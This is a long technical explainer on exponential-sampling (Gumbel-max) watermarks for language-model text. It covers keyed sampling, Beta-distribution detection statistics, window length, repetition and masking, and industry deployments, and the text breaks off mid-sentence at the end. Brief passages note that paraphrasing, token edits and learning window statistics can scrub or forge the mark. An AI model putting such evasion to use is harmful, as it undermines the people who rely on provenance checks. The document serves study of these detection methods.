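# Exponential-sampling (EXP) watermarks for language models: seeded sampling and Gamma-based detection

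## Marking text through a language model's random choices

A text watermark is a statistical signal in the wording of machine-generated text. Readers cannot see it, but anyone who holds a secret key can test for it. The EXP watermark, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022 while working at OpenAI, puts the signal into the random choices a language model already makes when generating text. It changes the source of the random numbers used for those choices, but leaves the model's probabilities as they are and adds no hidden characters.

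### From probabilities to words

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The GPT models of 2022 had a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, according to Aaronson's *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. For each position, the model computes the probability of every token given the tokens so far. These probabilities form the next-token distribution, and p_v is the probability of token v. Software outside the neural network then draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

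The unfinished sentence "The weather today was cold and" comes from Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "grey" a probability of 0.5, "overcast" 0.3, "wet" 0.2 and every other continuation zero. A simple sampler chooses the word by drawing a random number between 0 and 1. It writes "grey" if the number is below 0.5, "overcast" if it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and "wet" if it is above 0.8. In a thousand runs of the same prompt, about 500 continue with "grey", 300 with "overcast" and 200 with "wet".

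Two settings can alter the distribution before the draw. Temperature, written T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. At T = 0.5 the three words have probabilities 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105, and as T falls to zero the probability of "grey" approaches 1. Truncation removes the least likely candidates. The symbol p_v means the probability after both adjustments, which is the one the draw uses.

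### Replacing the source of randomness

Computers usually make such draws with a pseudorandom formula, whose output only looks random, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *This is fine*. A watermark replaces that formula with a pseudorandom function that takes a secret key and the last few tokens of the text (the window) and returns numbers between 0 and 1. These numbers look like ordinary random draws to anyone without the key, but anyone who has it can later recompute them exactly from the text alone.

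Anthropic compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi, starting at some distant digit, instead of rolling a die. The game plays the same, but someone who knew about pi and had a record of the moves could work out afterwards where they probably came from.

Suppose that in the weather sentence the function returns 0.62 for the window ending in "was cold and", so the sampler writes "overcast". A different window or key would have given a different number, and across many keys "grey" still appears half the time. The watermark therefore doesn't make any word more likely on average, unlike green-list watermarks, which raise the probabilities of the words that the key selects.

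Checking text from this simple sampler requires the model and the prompt, because the checker must know that "overcast" occupied the stretch from 0.5 to 0.8 to see that 0.62 should lead to it. Detection in Aaronson's scheme requires neither. The function gives each candidate token v its own keyed value r_v, and the sampling rule combines r_v with p_v so that the winning token tends to have a high keyed value. The detector looks up the keyed value of each token in the text. If these values are higher than expected by chance, the text probably came from a model that used the key.

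### Testing for the key

"Higher than chance" is defined relative to a null hypothesis, the assumption that the text was written without the key in question. This assumption holds for text from a human author, a different company's model, or the same model under a different key.

Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, a technical post by the French AI company, illustrates the test with coins. Someone generates heads and tails with a keyed pseudorandom function instead of tossing a coin. A fair coin would match 12 of these flips in a row with probability 2^-12, about 0.00024, so a full match is strong evidence that the key was used. For a partial match, the p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis of a fair coin, of matching at least as many flips as observed. It is 13/4096, or 0.3%, for 11 matches out of 12, and 79/4096, or 1.9%, for 10 out of 12.

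A detector flags a text when the p-value falls below some threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of unwatermarked texts it flags, and the detection rate is the share of watermarked texts it flags. Raising the threshold increases both rates. Suppose the record of the keyed flips contains errors, so that each flip matches with probability 0.9. A detector that requires at least 11 matches flags 66% of such records, with a false-positive rate of 0.3%. Requiring only 10 raises the detection rate to 89% and the false-positive rate to 1.9%.

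A detection rate means little without its false-positive rate, and for text it also depends on length and subject. In *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, Rijo (2026) reports that OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, was detected in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages, both at a target false-positive rate of 1%.

A p-value is easy to misread as the probability that a text is unmarked. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, of which 100 carry a watermark. With a false-positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 80%, it flags 99 of the 9,900 unmarked essays and 80 of the marked ones, so more than half of the flagged essays are unmarked. The probability that Claude partly wrote a text also depends on how common Claude's writing is among the texts examined. No test can therefore determine it from the words alone,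 although Anthropic describes its detector as doing so. Stricter thresholds greatly reduce the share of flags that are wrong, but they require longer texts.

### Open and forced choices

The watermark can act only where the model has a choice. Entropy measures how much choice there is at a given position:

H = −Σ p_v ln p_v

The sum runs over all candidate tokens, and using natural logarithms gives the entropy in nats. For the weather sentence, H is 1.03 nats, close to the maximum of ln 3 = 1.10 that three equally likely words would give. Anthropic contrasts it with a sentence that names Isaac Newton's most famous work but breaks off after "Principia". If "Mathematica" has probability 1, the entropy is zero. Every random number then leads to the same word, so the word carries no information about the key. Even if "Mathematica" has probability 0.99 and one other word has 0.01, the entropy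 is only 0.056 nats.

Average entropy varies widely between kinds of text. In an essay, the model has an open choice every few words, but it has few such choices in computer code and short factual answers. When a person asks a model to correct only the grammar of a draft, the model chooses almost none of the words, and its corrections may be too few for the watermark to be detected. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) measured this effect in code marked with SynthID-Text, a related watermark from Google DeepMind. Detection stayed near chance on two models with public weights.

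### The proposal at OpenAI

Aaronson is a theorist of quantum computing at the University of Texas at Austin. People at OpenAI had read his blog, and in the spring of 2022 the company invited him to spend a year working on the foundations of AI safety. He told Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, that he was very sceptical at first, having studied AI for only a year or two in graduate school.

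Watermarking became Aaronson's main project. He presented it in a November 2022 lecture to a student club in Austin and then posted the transcript on his blog. The aim was to make it much harder to pass off a model's output as a person's. He mentioned plagiarism, mass-produced propaganda and imitating someone's style to incriminate them, and said that nearly every misuse he could think of depended on hiding the model's involvement.

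In the lecture, Aaronson explained the idea without giving the full formula. A keyed function assigns a value to each short run of consecutive tokens, and the detector adds up these values over the text. If the model rates several tokens as equally probable, the sampler takes the one with the highest value. The choice looks uniformly random to anyone without the key, but someone with the key can see that the total is suspiciously large. Aaronson said the case of unequal probabilities was "a little more technical". He had also proved an upper bound on the number of tokens needed for detection, as a function of the average entropy. Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, had built a working prototype, and in their trials a few hundred tokens gave a reasonable signal.

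An alternative to watermarking is to store everything the model writes and search the archive later. Aaronson thought this possible, and perhaps necessary in serious criminal cases, but he objected that answering queries about the archive could reveal how other people had been using the model. He also noted that an archive cannot separate text that only GPT would have produced from text that anyone might produce, such as a list of the first hundred primes. He acknowledged that the watermark would survive a few inserted or deleted words, but not a paraphrase by another AI.

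He hoped that OpenAI would include the scheme in future GPT releases, but the company had still not released it by May 2026. In 2024, OpenAI publicly explained why it had not released its text watermark. Nemecek and colleagues list among its reasons that even a low false-positive rate produces many wrongful flags at scale, and that the burden would fall disproportionately on non-native speakers, who rely more on AI for help with writing. The ease of removing the mark also counted against releasing it. In October 2025, *Position* (2025), a paper on the incentives for watermarking, counted Google's SynthID as the only deployed text watermark.

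### Three names for one rule

The full rule picks the token with the largest value of r_v^(1/p_v). Its names come from three ways of writing the same comparison. Taking logarithms and changing the sign turns the largest r_v^(1/p_v) into the smallest −ln(r_v)/p_v. Each of these quantities follows an exponential distribution, the standard model for a random waiting time, with rate p_v. Hence "exponential minimum sampling" and the short form EXP. A second logarithm and another change of sign turn the comparison into a search for the largest value of

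ln p_v + G_v, where G_v = −ln(−ln r_v).

The term G_v follows the Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use to model the maximum of many random quantities, so the procedure is also called the "Gumbel-max" watermark. Given the same keyed values, all three versions select the same token. *TextSeal2* (2026), a paper from Meta, uses the Gumbel name and credits Aaronson and Kirchner with the earliest scheme of this kind.

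### Text watermarks in late 2026

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to ensure that outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated", in the wording quoted by CREATe, a copyright research centre. By then, about 190 organisations had signed a voluntary code of practice that accepts watermarking as one way to comply. Systems already on the market before that date had until 2 December to comply (Cornelißen, 2026, *Mistral kennzeichnet jetzt seine KI-Ausgaben*).

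Google has used SynthID-Text in its Gemini products since 2024, without needing such a push. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that future Claude models would carry a version of SynthID-Text, which it places in a family of methods that goes back to Aaronson's proposal. Anthropic applies the mark worldwide because it has no durable way to restrict it by region. Its detector is available to certain groups, including regulators, journalists and independent researchers, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. In *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, Aaronson called Anthropic's method "a watermarking scheme like mine" and was surprised to see it happen after four years.

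OpenAI followed on 5 October with textGrain, in a narrower rollout than Anthropic's. The mark is the default for eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, phased in over several weeks, and is optional for API customers everywhere. Only approved researchers and expert organisations can use the detector. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* still describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

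Outsiders can check little of this. Nemecek and colleagues point out that tests of a published method do not establish how a company's product behaves, because the product may use different strength settings, key management and detector calibration. They were writing about Google and Anthropic, but the same applies to any provider that keeps its configuration private.

The schemes closest to Aaronson's original come from Meta and Mistral, which have both published their methods. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Meta's watermark, which uses Gumbel-max sampling, in May, and *TextSeal2* followed in October. Mistral described its own Gumbel-max scheme, Keyrings, on 2 December. The same day, it began marking output in its products with a feature that builds on Keyrings and on a watermarking tool it had open-sourced in the summer. The mark is always on in Mistral's assistant,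 Vibe, and optional for API customers, as the company's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency* explains. Mistral also opened a web page where anyone can submit a text for checking.

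## Choosing the next token by an exponential race

Aaronson's rule picks the token with the largest r_v^(1/p_v), where p_v is the model's probability for token v and r_v is the value the pseudorandom function computes from the key, the window and v.

Since the keyed value r_v lies between 0 and 1, raising it to a power above 1 shrinks it, and unlikely tokens get the highest powers. A token with probability 0.5 has its keyed value squared. For a token with probability 0.01, the power is 100, which reduces a keyed value of 0.9 to less than 0.00003. Such a token can still be chosen, but only if its keyed value is very close to 1.

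### Three forms of the rule

Besides the largest r_v^(1/p_v), the rule has two other forms. One picks the smallest value of

t_v = −ln(r_v)/p_v,

and the other picks the largest ln p_v + G_v, where G_v is the Gumbel noise. This sum equals −ln(t_v), so it is largest exactly where t_v is smallest.

*GumbelSoft* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents the third form as a separate watermark called Logits-Addition and shows that it generates the same tokens as Aaronson's rule. Its detector differs by adding up the tokens' Gumbel values instead of Aaronson's scores.

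The middle form is the easiest to picture. *TextSeal2* describes it as a race in which each candidate token v runs in its own lane of length −ln(r_v) at speed p_v, finishing at time t_v. A likely token runs fast, and a high keyed value r_v shortens the lane. The model writes the token that finishes first.

### The weather sentence again

In the sentence "The weather today was cold and", the candidates "grey", "overcast" and "wet" had probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose the pseudorandom function gives them the keyed values 0.60, 0.80 and 0.30.

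| Token | p_v | r_v | r_v^(1/p_v) | −ln(r_v)/p_v | ln p_v + G_v |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| grey | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.360 | 1.02 | −0.02 |
| overcast | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.475 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| wet | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.002 | 6.02 | −1.80 |

"Overcast" wins, although "grey" is more likely. The lane for "overcast" is less than half as long (0.22 against 0.51), so it finishes first despite its lower speed. Since "overcast" has a keyed value of 0.80, "grey" would have needed a value above 0.69 to win, and "wet" would have needed one above 0.86.

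Nothing in this calculation is random once the key and the window are fixed. Running it again gives "overcast" again.

### Why each token keeps its probability

The proof assumes that the keyed values behave like independent uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. For any t ≥ 0, −ln(r_v) exceeds t exactly when r_v is below e^(−t), which happens with probability e^(−t). So −ln(r_v) follows the exponential distribution with rate 1.

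Dividing −ln(r_v) by p_v gives a finishing time t_v that is exponential with rate p_v and mean 1/p_v. This is because t_v exceeds t when −ln(r_v) exceeds p_v·t, which has probability e^(−p_v t). On average, "grey" would take 2 units of time to finish, "overcast" 3.3 and "wet" 5.

For v to win at time t, it must finish at t and every other token w must still be running. The probability density of this event is

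p_v e^(−p_v t) · ∏ e^(−p_w t) = p_v e^(−t),

where the product runs over all tokens other than v. The exponents add up to −t because the probabilities sum to 1. Integrating over all times from zero to infinity leaves

P(v wins) = p_v.

Sander and colleagues credit the argument to Aaronson and Kirchner, and *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) gives a formal version. *CertMark* (Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda, 2026) also covers the edge cases. A token with probability zero never finishes, so it cannot win. The probability that two tokens finish at the same moment is zero. If only one token has positive probability, it always wins.

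Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, call a sampling rule distortion-free if, over random choices of the key, it selects each token with exactly the probability the model assigns. The proof covers a single draw with fresh keyed values, but not a repeated window in a text, which produces the same values again.

That a watermark can leave the probabilities unchanged was the main thing people found counterintuitive, according to Aaronson, in *Theory and AI Alignment*.

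### Why this formula

Picking the token with the largest product p_v·r_v would be simpler and would also favour likely tokens with high keyed values, but it would distort the probabilities. In the weather sentence, it would select "grey" 66% of the time, "overcast" 26% and "wet" 9%, instead of 50%, 30% and 20%.

*A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2024) examines which other formulas would work, among rules that compute a number V(p_v, r_v) for each token and pick the token with the largest value. It adds the natural requirement that merging two tokens into one, with their combined probability, should leave the rule's behaviour unchanged. The larger of V(p_a, r_a) and V(p_b, r_b) must then have the same distribution as V(p_a + p_b, r), where r is a single uniform number.

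The exponential race satisfies this. If "overcast" and "wet" have rates 0.3 and 0.2, the earlier of their finishing times is exponential with rate 0.5, the same as for a single token with probability 0.5.

The requirement also leaves very little freedom, at least for rules in which V rises with r. Write F_p(x) for the probability that V(p, r) is at most x. The larger of two independent numbers is at most x only when both are, so

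F_a(x) · F_b(x) = F_(a+b)(x).

This implies F_p(x) = F_1(x)^p. Because V increases with r, the probability of a value no larger than V(p, r) is r, so F_1(V)^p = r and F_1(V) = r^(1/p). Ranking tokens by V is therefore the same as ranking them by r^(1/p), which is Aaronson's rule.

Inverse-transform sampling, which draws a single number instead of one for each token, also preserves the model's probabilities. Sander and colleagues list it as equivalent to Aaronson's rule, but only the probabilities are the same. With the same key, the two methods often choose different tokens.

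### What the winning token reveals

The detector uses only the keyed values r_v of the tokens in the text. These values provide evidence of the watermark because the fact that a token won the race gives information about its r_v.

In the proof, the density of v winning at time t came out as p_v e^(−t), a product of one factor for the token and one for the time. The winning time is therefore exponential with rate 1, whichever token wins. If v wins at time t, its keyed value must be e^(−p_v t), which is at most x when t is at least −ln(x)/p_v. So

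P(r_v ≤ x, given that v won) = x^(1/p_v).

This is the Beta(1/p_v, 1) distribution, whose density is (1/p_v)·r^(1/p_v − 1) and whose mean is 1/(1 + p_v).

Batorski and colleagues derive the same result by holding r_v fixed and computing the probability that v wins. A rival w loses if r_w is below r_v^(p_w/p_v). Because r_w is uniform on [0, 1], this threshold is also the probability that w loses. Multiplying the thresholds for all the rivals gives v's probability of winning, r_v^((1 − p_v)/p_v). With a keyed value of 0.80, "overcast" wins 59% of the time, compared with 30% averaged over all keyed values. Tokens with high keyed values win more often, so high values are over-represented among the winners.

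The effect is strongest for unlikely tokens, which run slowly and can win only on a short lane.

| Probability of the winner | Mean keyed value | Median | Share above 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 0.503 | 0.503 | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.707 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.769 | 0.812 | 30% |
| 0.2 | 0.833 | 0.871 | 41% |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.993 | over 99.9% |

A token with probability 1 carries no signal because its random number follows Beta(1, 1), which is the same uniform distribution as in text written without the key. At a probability of 0.99, the difference from uniform is tiny.

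To find the distribution of the keyed value before knowing which token wins, weight each Beta density by the probability of that token winning. The factors p_v and 1/p_v cancel, and the overall density is

f(r) = Σ r^(1/p_v − 1),

with the sum running over all tokens of positive probability. Ma (2026), in *Predictive Likelihood Ratios for Language Model Watermark Detection*, gives a short proof of this formula and of the matching cumulative probability, Σ p_v r^(1/p_v).

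For the weather sentence, the density is r + r^(7/3) + r^4. It is close to zero for small r and rises to 3 at r = 1, where each of the three candidates contributes 1. About 27% of winning tokens have a keyed value above 0.9, and 16% have one below 0.5.

A person who writes the same sentence without the key picks the word independently of its keyed value r. So r is uniform, with a 10% chance of being above 0.9 and a 50% chance of being below 0.5. Watermarked text has more high values of r, which gives it a larger total when the detector adds up the score −ln(1 − r) over the text.

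When all K candidates are equally likely, every exponent 1/p_v is the same, so the rule picks the candidate with the highest keyed value. Aaronson described this special case in his 2022 lecture. In this case the chosen value has density K·r^(K−1), the density of the largest of K uniform numbers.

Ma notes that the most likely token's probability does not by itself determine the density of the winning keyed value. Suppose "grey" keeps its probability of 0.5. If a single rival has the other half, the winning keyed value averages 0.667. If "overcast" and "wet" share that half, the average is 0.731. If 500 words have a probability of 0.001 each, the average is 0.833, because a word that rare wins only when its keyed value is almost 1. A detector without the model cannot tell from the text which case applies.

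### The algorithm

The following procedure chooses one token. It starts from the model's logits, the raw numbers the model computes for each token before converting them into probabilities.

```
Input:  logit l_v for every token v
        temperature T > 0 and top-p threshold c
        secret key and window (the last h tokens)

1.  p_v ← exp(l_v / T), rescaled to sum to 1
2.  C ← smallest set of the likeliest tokens whose
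        probabilities sum to at least c
3.  rescale p_v over C so that it sums to 1
4.  for each v in C with p_v > 0:
5.      r_v ← PRF(key, window, v), strictly between 0 and 1
6.      t_v ← −ln(r_v) / p_v
7.  output the token with the smallest t_v
```

The detector repeats only line 5, and only for the token that appears in the text.

Temperature and the model's other sampling settings are applied before the race. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes the weather probabilities to 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105. With the same keyed values as before, "grey" now finishes at 0.78 and "overcast" at 0.94, so "grey" wins. Applying the temperature later would be a mistake, because dividing every candidate's finished sum ln p_v + G_v by the same T doesn't change the winner.

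The signal disappears as T approaches zero, so the watermark needs a nonzero temperature, which Aaronson states as a condition of the scheme.

Top-p truncation keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, it removes "wet" and keeps "grey" and "overcast", whose probabilities are rescaled to 0.625 and 0.375. Rescaling multiplies both remaining finishing times by 0.8, so "overcast" still beats "grey". Truncation can therefore change a race's outcome only by removing the token that would have won.

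Truncation can, however, remove evidence of the watermark. If "Mathematica" has probability 0.99 after "Principia", a threshold of 0.95 eliminates every alternative and raises that probability to 1, so the word loses the faint signal it carried.

### Why programs use logarithms

The three forms are identical in exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers with limited precision. Take a token with probability 0.001 and keyed value 0.4. The power form requires 0.4^1000, or about 10^−398. The smallest positive number in the standard 64-bit format is about 5 × 10^−324, so the computer stores zero. Other unlikely tokens also become zero, so their order is lost. The logarithmic form gives ln(0.4)/0.001, or about −916, which the same format can store without trouble.

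This problem mostly affects losing tokens. The winner's r_v^(1/p_v) equals e^(−t), where t is the winning time, and is uniform between 0 and 1, so it almost never comes near the lower limit. Working with logarithms also lets a program skip computing the probabilities. The logits divided by T differ from ln p_v only by a constant shared by all tokens, so the program can exclude truncated tokens and add Gumbel noise directly to the remaining scaled logits.

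Keyed values of exactly 0 or 1 cause problems. A value of 1 gives a finishing time of zero, so even an extremely unlikely token would win, and its detection score −ln(1 − r) would be infinite. A value of 0 gives an infinite finishing time. Batorski and colleagues avoid both by placing the keyed values at the midpoints of 2^53 equal steps between 0 and 1. Their implementation then picks the token with the largest ln(r_v)/p_v.

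Keyed values need fine spacing near 1 because rare tokens win with values close to 1. When a token with probability one in a million wins, its keyed value is within 7 × 10^−7 of 1 half the time. In the 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers just below 1 are 6 × 10^−8 apart, so only about a dozen distinct values fit into that range. Rounding can therefore produce ties and shift the probabilities of rare tokens, even though the formula preserves them exactly.

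## Seeding from preceding tokens and what "distortion-free" covers

Both the sampler and the detector compute the keyed values r_v with a pseudorandom function, from the key, the window and the candidate token.

With a window of h = 3, the sampler goes through these steps at each position:

1. It takes the last three tokens. In "The weather today was cold and", these are "was", "cold" and "and".
2. It combines their vocabulary numbers with the secret key and the number of one candidate, such as "overcast".
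3. It feeds the combination to the pseudorandom function and reads the output as a number between 0 and 1. This is r_v for "overcast".
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for the other candidates, runs the race and appends the winner. If "overcast" wins, the next window is "cold and overcast".

As a shortcut, some programs use the key and the window to set the starting state, or seed, of an ordinary random number generator, which then produces one number for each token in the vocabulary.

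Mantri and Wang (2026), in *Lecture 7*, notes from an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, give the formal definition of a pseudorandom function. It is a family of functions F_k, one for each key k, that anyone with the key can compute quickly. An efficient algorithm A may query either F_k or a truly random function R and must guess which one it has. The family is pseudorandom if, for every such A,

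Pr[A outputs 1 with F_k] − Pr[A outputs 1 with R] ≤ 2^(−λ).

The number λ is called the security parameter. The key must be at least λ bits long, because an attacker could guess a shorter key with probability above 2^(−λ).

Watermarking software often uses simpler functions. *TextSeal2* proves its results for an ideal function but runs on splitmix64, a fast mixing function with no claim to cryptographic secrecy. Its predecessor, TextSeal, used a function with only 8,191 possible outputs. This is too coarse for rare tokens, which are chosen only when their values are very close to 1. In a simulation on 8,059 positions from real answers, *TextSeal2* found that this function made the chosen tokens less surprising than they should have been, by an average of 0.001 nats per token overall and 0.042 nats at the few positions with 101 to 1,000 candidates. The newer version therefore uses 53 bits.

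### What the detector needs

The detector needs the key, the pseudorandom function, the window length and the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). It doesn't need the prompt, the model, the temperature or a record of which other tokens were candidates.

The detector needs the same tokenizer as the model because the function works on token IDs, not letters. If the model wrote "overcast" as one token and the detector splits it into "over" and "cast", the detector looks up the wrong values for that word and for the next few tokens, whose windows contain it. Those tokens score no better than chance.

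The detector can't score the first h tokens of an answer without the prompt, which it usually doesn't have, because their windows reach back into it. Scoring therefore starts at token h + 1. *TextSeal2* gives the example "The cat sat on the floor and fell asleep in the sun." This sentence has 13 tokens, including the full stop, and yields 10 scores with h = 3. A passage copied from the middle of an answer likewise loses only its first h scores, and the detector doesn't need to know where the passage stood in the original.

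MarkLLM, an open-source toolkit that implements nine watermarks, calls the window length "prefix_length". The EXP configuration file printed in *MARKLLM* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sets it to 4, so a detector that sees only a 200-token answer can score 196 tokens. The file's default key, 15485863 (the millionth prime), is fine for experiments, but anyone who has read the file can recompute the keyed values, so a real service would need its own key.

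### Choosing the window length

Changing one token destroys that token's score and alters the windows of the next h tokens. If someone replaces a random share e of the tokens, a token and its whole window survive with probability of about (1 − e)^(h+1). Shorter windows therefore survive edits better. At e = 10%, the probability is 81% for h = 1, 66% for h = 3 and 31% for h = 10.

One drawback of short windows is that they make forgery easier. A person without the key can collect many watermarked answers and learn which tokens tend to follow a given window, and short windows leave fewer combinations to learn. *Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks* (2025) tries to avoid the trade-off between resisting edits and resisting forgery. It keeps a long window but lets many different windows lead to the same keyed values, so an edit to the window sometimes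 leaves those values unchanged. Having fewer distinct sets of values could harm the text, so the final scheme, SEEK, divides the vocabulary into parts and constructs the watermark separately for each.

The other drawback is repetition. With h = 1, the model uses the same keyed values after every "the". Longer windows recur less often, but they still recur, and how often depends on the kind of text. *TextSeal2* measured this with h = 3:

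| Kind of text | Positions that repeat an earlier window |
| --- | --- |
| Prose answers of 1,024 tokens | 2.3% |
| Answers to MBPP coding problems | 11% |
| Reasoning traces on ELI5 questions | 16% |
| Reasoning traces on MBPP coding problems | 34% |

ELI5 is a set of questions asking for simple explanations, and MBPP is a set of short Python programming problems. A reasoning trace is the working a model writes before its answer. The traces ran to as many as 2,048 tokens, twice the length of the prose answers. This accounts for some of the difference, since a longer text has more earlier windows to repeat. But reasoning traces also restate the problem and repeat expressions, and code reuses the same names and punctuation.

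### When a window repeats

Suppose a weather diary contains "was cold and" twice, and both times the model gives "grey" a probability of 0.5, "overcast" 0.3 and "wet" 0.2. With h = 3, the two windows are identical, so the function returns the same three keyed values and the sampler selects the same token both times.

| Words in the two places | Ordinary sampling | Watermark, averaged over keys |
| --- | --- | --- |
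| "grey" twice | 25% | 50% |
| "overcast" twice | 9% | 30% |
| "wet" twice | 4% | 20% |
| two different words | 62% | 0% |

Taken separately, each place still has "grey" 50% of the time, "overcast" 30% and "wet" 20%. But the pair has the wrong distribution, because the two words can no longer differ.

A model often lowers the probability of a word it has just used, but this only partly prevents the watermark from repeating the word. Suppose the model gives "grey" a probability of 0.5 the first time and, after choosing it, gives "grey" 0.3 and "overcast" 0.5 the second time. Ordinary sampling repeats "grey" 30% of the time, but the watermark repeats it 60% of the time. "Grey" wins the second race for 30% of all keys, and it also wins the first race for each of those keys because its odds were better there. Since "grey" wins the first race for 50% of all keys, it is repeated in 30/50, or 60%,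 of those cases.

The proof that each token keeps its probability requires the keyed values to be independent of the text so far. They are independent the first time a window occurs. When the window recurs, the text already contains the token selected the first time, which probably had a high keyed value.

Repetition can also lead to more repetition, because if a repeated window produces the same token as before, the next window is a repeat too. The text then continues to repeat until the model's probabilities change enough to produce a different token, or until the text ends.

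### Four levels of "distortion-free"

A watermark can therefore preserve the distribution of a single token without preserving that of a whole text. Researchers distinguish four levels of this guarantee:

| Level | What must match ordinary sampling | Plain EXP watermark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One token | The probability of each next token after a fixed text, averaged over keys | Yes |
| One text | The probability of every complete answer, averaged over keys | Only if no window repeats |
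| Many texts | The joint probability of several answers written with the same key | No |
| Undetectability | Everything an efficient test can learn without the key, from as many answers as it can request | No |

The names vary from author to author. Kuditipudi and colleagues use "distortion-free" for a sampling rule that meets the first level, and a lemma extends this to the whole text when the rule never reuses its random numbers. Gao and Wang (2026) call the second level "distribution freeness" in *Lecture 8*, from the same MIT course. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) uses "distortion-freeness" for a version of the fourth level. *TextSeal2* calls Aaronson's scheme the earliest distortion-free watermark, while Kuditipudi and colleagues deny that it is distortion-free. These claims are compatible because *TextSeal2* applies the term to single tokens and Kuditipudi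 and colleagues apply it to whole texts.

### The objection to hashing earlier tokens

Kuditipudi and colleagues argue that Aaronson's scheme and the green-list watermark, which both compute their random numbers from a fixed number of preceding tokens, bias the text towards certain k-grams, or runs of k consecutive tokens (here k = h + 1, the window and the token after it). They say the bias is clearly visible in their experiments, for example with the prompt "Give me a list of 20 movies." With h = 1, the window before each title is the full stop after its number, so the first token of every title is chosen using the same keyed values. A longer window makes the bias less noticeable, but a single edit destroys more of the signal.

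Their own scheme takes the random numbers from a secret list, based on each token's position in the text instead of the tokens before it. If an answer is no longer than the list, the scheme uses each entry at most once, so the whole text follows the model's distribution exactly. Detection is slower because the detector must find which part of the list matches the text.

The scheme starts each answer at a random point in the list, so different answers mostly use different numbers. For two 200-token answers to avoid any overlap 99% of the time, the list needs about 40,000 entries. Avoiding overlap among more answers requires a longer list, and the detector's running time grows in proportion to the list's length.

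### Drawing fresh numbers when a window recurs

A simpler way to meet the objection is to keep the window and have the sampler record which windows it has already used in the current answer. When a window recurs, the sampler draws fresh random numbers for that position instead of using the key. This is called repeated-context masking, and *TextSeal2* credits it to the Google DeepMind team behind SynthID-Text. In the weather diary, the first "was cold and" gets keyed values and the second gets ordinary random ones, so the first can again be followed by "grey" and the second by "wet".

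Masking restores the guarantee for a single text. Each position uses either keyed values not yet used in the answer or fresh random numbers. Both are independent of the text so far, so the earlier proof applies at every position, and each next token has exactly the probability the model assigns it given the preceding tokens. The product of these probabilities is the model's probability for the complete answer. Like the single-token proof, this assumes an ideal pseudorandom function.

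However, the masked positions carry no watermark, and in the MBPP reasoning traces they would make up about a third of the text. AutoMark, a 2026 watermark from Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev, loses less of the watermark by continuing the old race instead of starting a new one. In the earlier example, "overcast" won at time 0.74, when "grey" still had 0.14 units of its lane left to run and "wet" had 1.06. The next time the same window occurs, "grey" and "wet" run only these remaining distances, while "overcast" gets a new lane of random length. "Grey" would then finish after 0.28 units of time, and "overcast" has only an 8% chance of beating it.

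This favours "grey" only for this particular key. Exponential waiting times are memoryless, so if a runner hasn't finished yet, its remaining distance has the same distribution as a complete new lane. Averaged over keys, the second race therefore gives the three words their usual 50%, 30% and 20%, whatever the first race produced. Part of the signal survives because "grey" and "wet" still depend on their original keyed values. *TextSeal2* found that continuing the race detected 3.8 percentage points more of the ELI5 traces at 256 tokens and 7.6 points more of the MBPP traces at 512 tokens than using each window only once.

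Neither method helps across answers. The sampler clears its record of used windows when an answer ends, so the next answer that contains "was cold and" starts with the original keyed values. If the model gives the usual three probabilities after these words in a thousand separate answers, all thousand continue with "overcast" under the example's key, instead of about 300. The bias towards certain k-grams that Kuditipudi and colleagues describe therefore remains, spread over many texts instead of concentrated in one. In the extreme case, the same prompt always produces the same answer.

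The sampler could store the windows it has used across all answers. But a popular service would soon use up every common window, and most of its later text would carry no watermark.

### What quality tests can show

If a watermark preserves the distribution of a whole text, it should not change the model's average performance. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, *TextSeal2* reports 70.6% accuracy with its watermark and 71.1% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

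Pan and colleagues found a very different result for code. The share of programming problems solved at the first attempt fell from 43% without a watermark to 20% with EXP. The same test suggests that repeated windows didn't cause the drop, because EXP-Edit, the toolkit's version of the scheme from Kuditipudi and colleagues, uses no windows and solved only 14%. The toolkit gives EXP-Edit a list of 420 random numbers for texts of 200 tokens, so it shouldn't reuse any within a text of that length.

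More likely, the watermarked and unwatermarked programs came from different sampling settings. "Distortion-free" means that the text is as good as text from ordinary sampling at the same temperature and truncation. With or without a watermark, a model that samples from its full distribution makes more mistakes in code than one that nearly always picks the most likely token.

### Undetectable watermarks

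The fourth level comes from cryptography. Christ, Gunn and Zamir, in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, imagine an efficient algorithm A that can send any prompts it likes to a model and read the answers. It doesn't have the key and must decide whether the model uses the watermark. The watermark is undetectable if, for every such A,

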